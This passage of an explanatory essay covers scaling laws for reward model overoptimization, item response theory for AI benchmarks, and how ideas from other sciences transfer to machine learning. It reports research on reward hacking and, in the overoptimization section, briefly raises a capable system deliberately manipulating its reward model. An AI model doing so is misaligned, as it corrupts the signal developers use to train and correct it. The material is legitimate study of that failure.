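Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Having people rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They had it choose between pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices. Finally, they selected answers using the smaller models' scores and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

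In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which compares the probabilities of answers before and after. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. They defined the distance d as its square root and found that the gold reward R follows

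R = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gold reward is 1.6 at a distance of 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It is back to 1.6 at a distance of 8 and to zero at 10, where all the selection has achieved nothing. These constants are only for illustration. In the experiments, choosing the best of 60,000 answers gave a distance of about 3.2.

The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000. When they extended the experiment to 60,000 answers, the formula predicted the results well. Training by reward followed a similar curve, R = d(a − b log d). Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so gold reward fell less. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

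Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus noise, where both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average will typically be about 1 point better than average in true quality. The noise halves the gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long.

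Two of the results would have surprised many economists. The larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one, though the researchers tested only two sizes. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original answers, a common remedy, had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. They also expect their formulas to fail for a system capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

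*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for training by reward also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. GPT-4 judged the answers, so this test also had no human judges.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

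√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL, or d². The best of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with the number of draws, and M comparisons can include at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further can't bring any more true reward and may reduce it.

They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion weights. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes it from the predicted curve. Either way, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with real human preferences and training an actual model to future work.

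### From exam questions to AI benchmarks

Examiners often have to compare students who took different exams. *Item response theory* makes this possible by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In the simplest version, devised by Georg Rasch, the probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)),

where C is the student's ability and D the difficulty of the question. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and two units to 88%. A later version multiplies C − D by a slope, which is larger for questions that separate strong students from weak ones more sharply.

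The method assumes that one ability explains most of the differences between students, and that once a student's ability is known, getting one question right does not help predict whether they will get the next one right. Neither assumption is exactly true of people, but both are close enough on a well-designed exam.

AI researchers have a similar problem, because developers test new models on new benchmarks and stop using the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the version with a slope to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Suppose all slopes are 1 and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. The hard benchmark is then one unit more difficult. If model B scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is one unit more capable than A, and it should score 88% on the easy one even though nobody has tested it there.

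Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The research organisation Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on their method, and says the index now covers 41 benchmarks. The index's units are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable in any useful sense.

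The estimates also agree with measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. The two measures aren't fully independent, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's method as another application of item response theory. METR's scale is easier to interpret, but Epoch's can combine more benchmarks.

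Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than that number predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may describe language models better than it describes people, because the models all learn by predicting similar text. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that two questions may depend on another shared factor, which would break the second assumption.

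*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions. Models differed in how well they did on questions with particular correct answers, such as "Yes" or "No". In one set of 250 questions about navigation, 145 had the answer "No", so a model that always said "No" would score 58% regardless of its ability to navigate. Two models differed by only 14 right answers in total, but when Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of these answer categories from the scores, the models moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

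Another problem is that the index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the S-shaped curve in the formula determines how many points an improvement is worth, and that other curves can fit the scores equally well. People also design new benchmarks to separate the best current models, so an apparent acceleration in AI may partly reflect a change in the benchmarks.

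Using educational testing this way is more modest than giving a chatbot a personality questionnaire. The index summarises how often models got tasks right, and researchers can check it by using it to predict other scores. Personality scores were supposed to reveal traits that would explain a chatbot's behaviour elsewhere, but they mostly didn't.

### Totals, parts and counterexamples

Loss, file size, reward and benchmark scores are totals that researchers can measure without knowing how a network works inside. Many of the ideas that failed were about internal parts, for example that each neuron has one job or that a fact can be edited in the layer where tracing finds it. This suggests the simple rule that ideas about measurable totals hold up if experiments confirm them, while ideas about internal parts fail.

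There are exceptions to the rule that ideas about totals carry over to neural networks better than ideas about parts. People expected the number of weights to predict test error, and it didn't, though both are totals. Optimisation theory wrongly led people to expect the loss, another total, to fall at every step. Questionnaire scores are also totals and are another exception. The language localiser, an idea about parts that came from neuroscience, did carry over, and it picked out internal units whose removal badly damaged language. Adaptive evaluation, the security practice of attacking a defence with a method built for it, concerns neither totals nor parts, and it carried over very well.

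Experiments don't separate the two groups either, because researchers also discovered the failures through experiments. How precisely someone stated the idea beforehand matters more. Gao's group had a formula before it tried 60,000 answers, and the result could have contradicted it. Kaplan's group gave a power of 0.73, which let others show that it was misleading and find out why. The comparison between evolution and training gives no number, so its supporters and critics can both cite the same history as support.

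A better explanation is that successful ideas rely on premises from their original fields that also hold for networks. Compression requires only probabilities, and Goodhart's law requires only an imperfect measure and pressure to raise it. Item response theory also fits this explanation, since its assumptions are partly true of language models and its results are partly reliable. The power laws fit less well, because nobody knew in advance that physics gave a good reason to expect them in networks. Researchers accepted them on the basis of measurements alone.

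The list of successes is also a biased sample, because people remember the ideas from physics that worked and seldom write about those that led nowhere. It therefore can't show that physicists' intuitions are usually right.

### Is machine learning more like physics or economics?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, compares machine learning to physics, biology and economics, where systems often behave in new ways as they get larger. A few ants wander around and starve, for example, while a large number form a colony that sustains itself. He expects similar changes in neural networks, so he doesn't trust current trends to continue unchanged.

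He still thinks findings can hold despite these changes. Biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria discovered principles that also apply to humans, although many of their colleagues thought viruses were too simple to be informative. Physicists have been even more successful at carrying results from one setting to another, helped by symmetries that networks may lack. Economists have found this much harder.

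Steinhardt thinks the main reason is that economists can rarely run controlled experiments. Researchers can train the same network twice with one change, faster than a biologist can breed animals. He therefore expects machine learning to yield laws as biology and physics have, though he says he could be wrong.

One reader doubted the comparison with biology because biologists already knew a lot about humans and could look for mechanisms that humans shared with simpler organisms. An alien who had studied only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent creatures on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. Researchers who use today's models to predict much more capable ones may be closer to the alien's position.

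Research on Goodhart's law supports Steinhardt's point about experiments. A central bank can't run the same economy a hundred times with different targets, but Gao and colleagues could train many reward models and plot the curve. This was cheap only because a model replaced the human raters. Experiments on the largest training runs are still slow and expensive, which is why developers need scaling laws.
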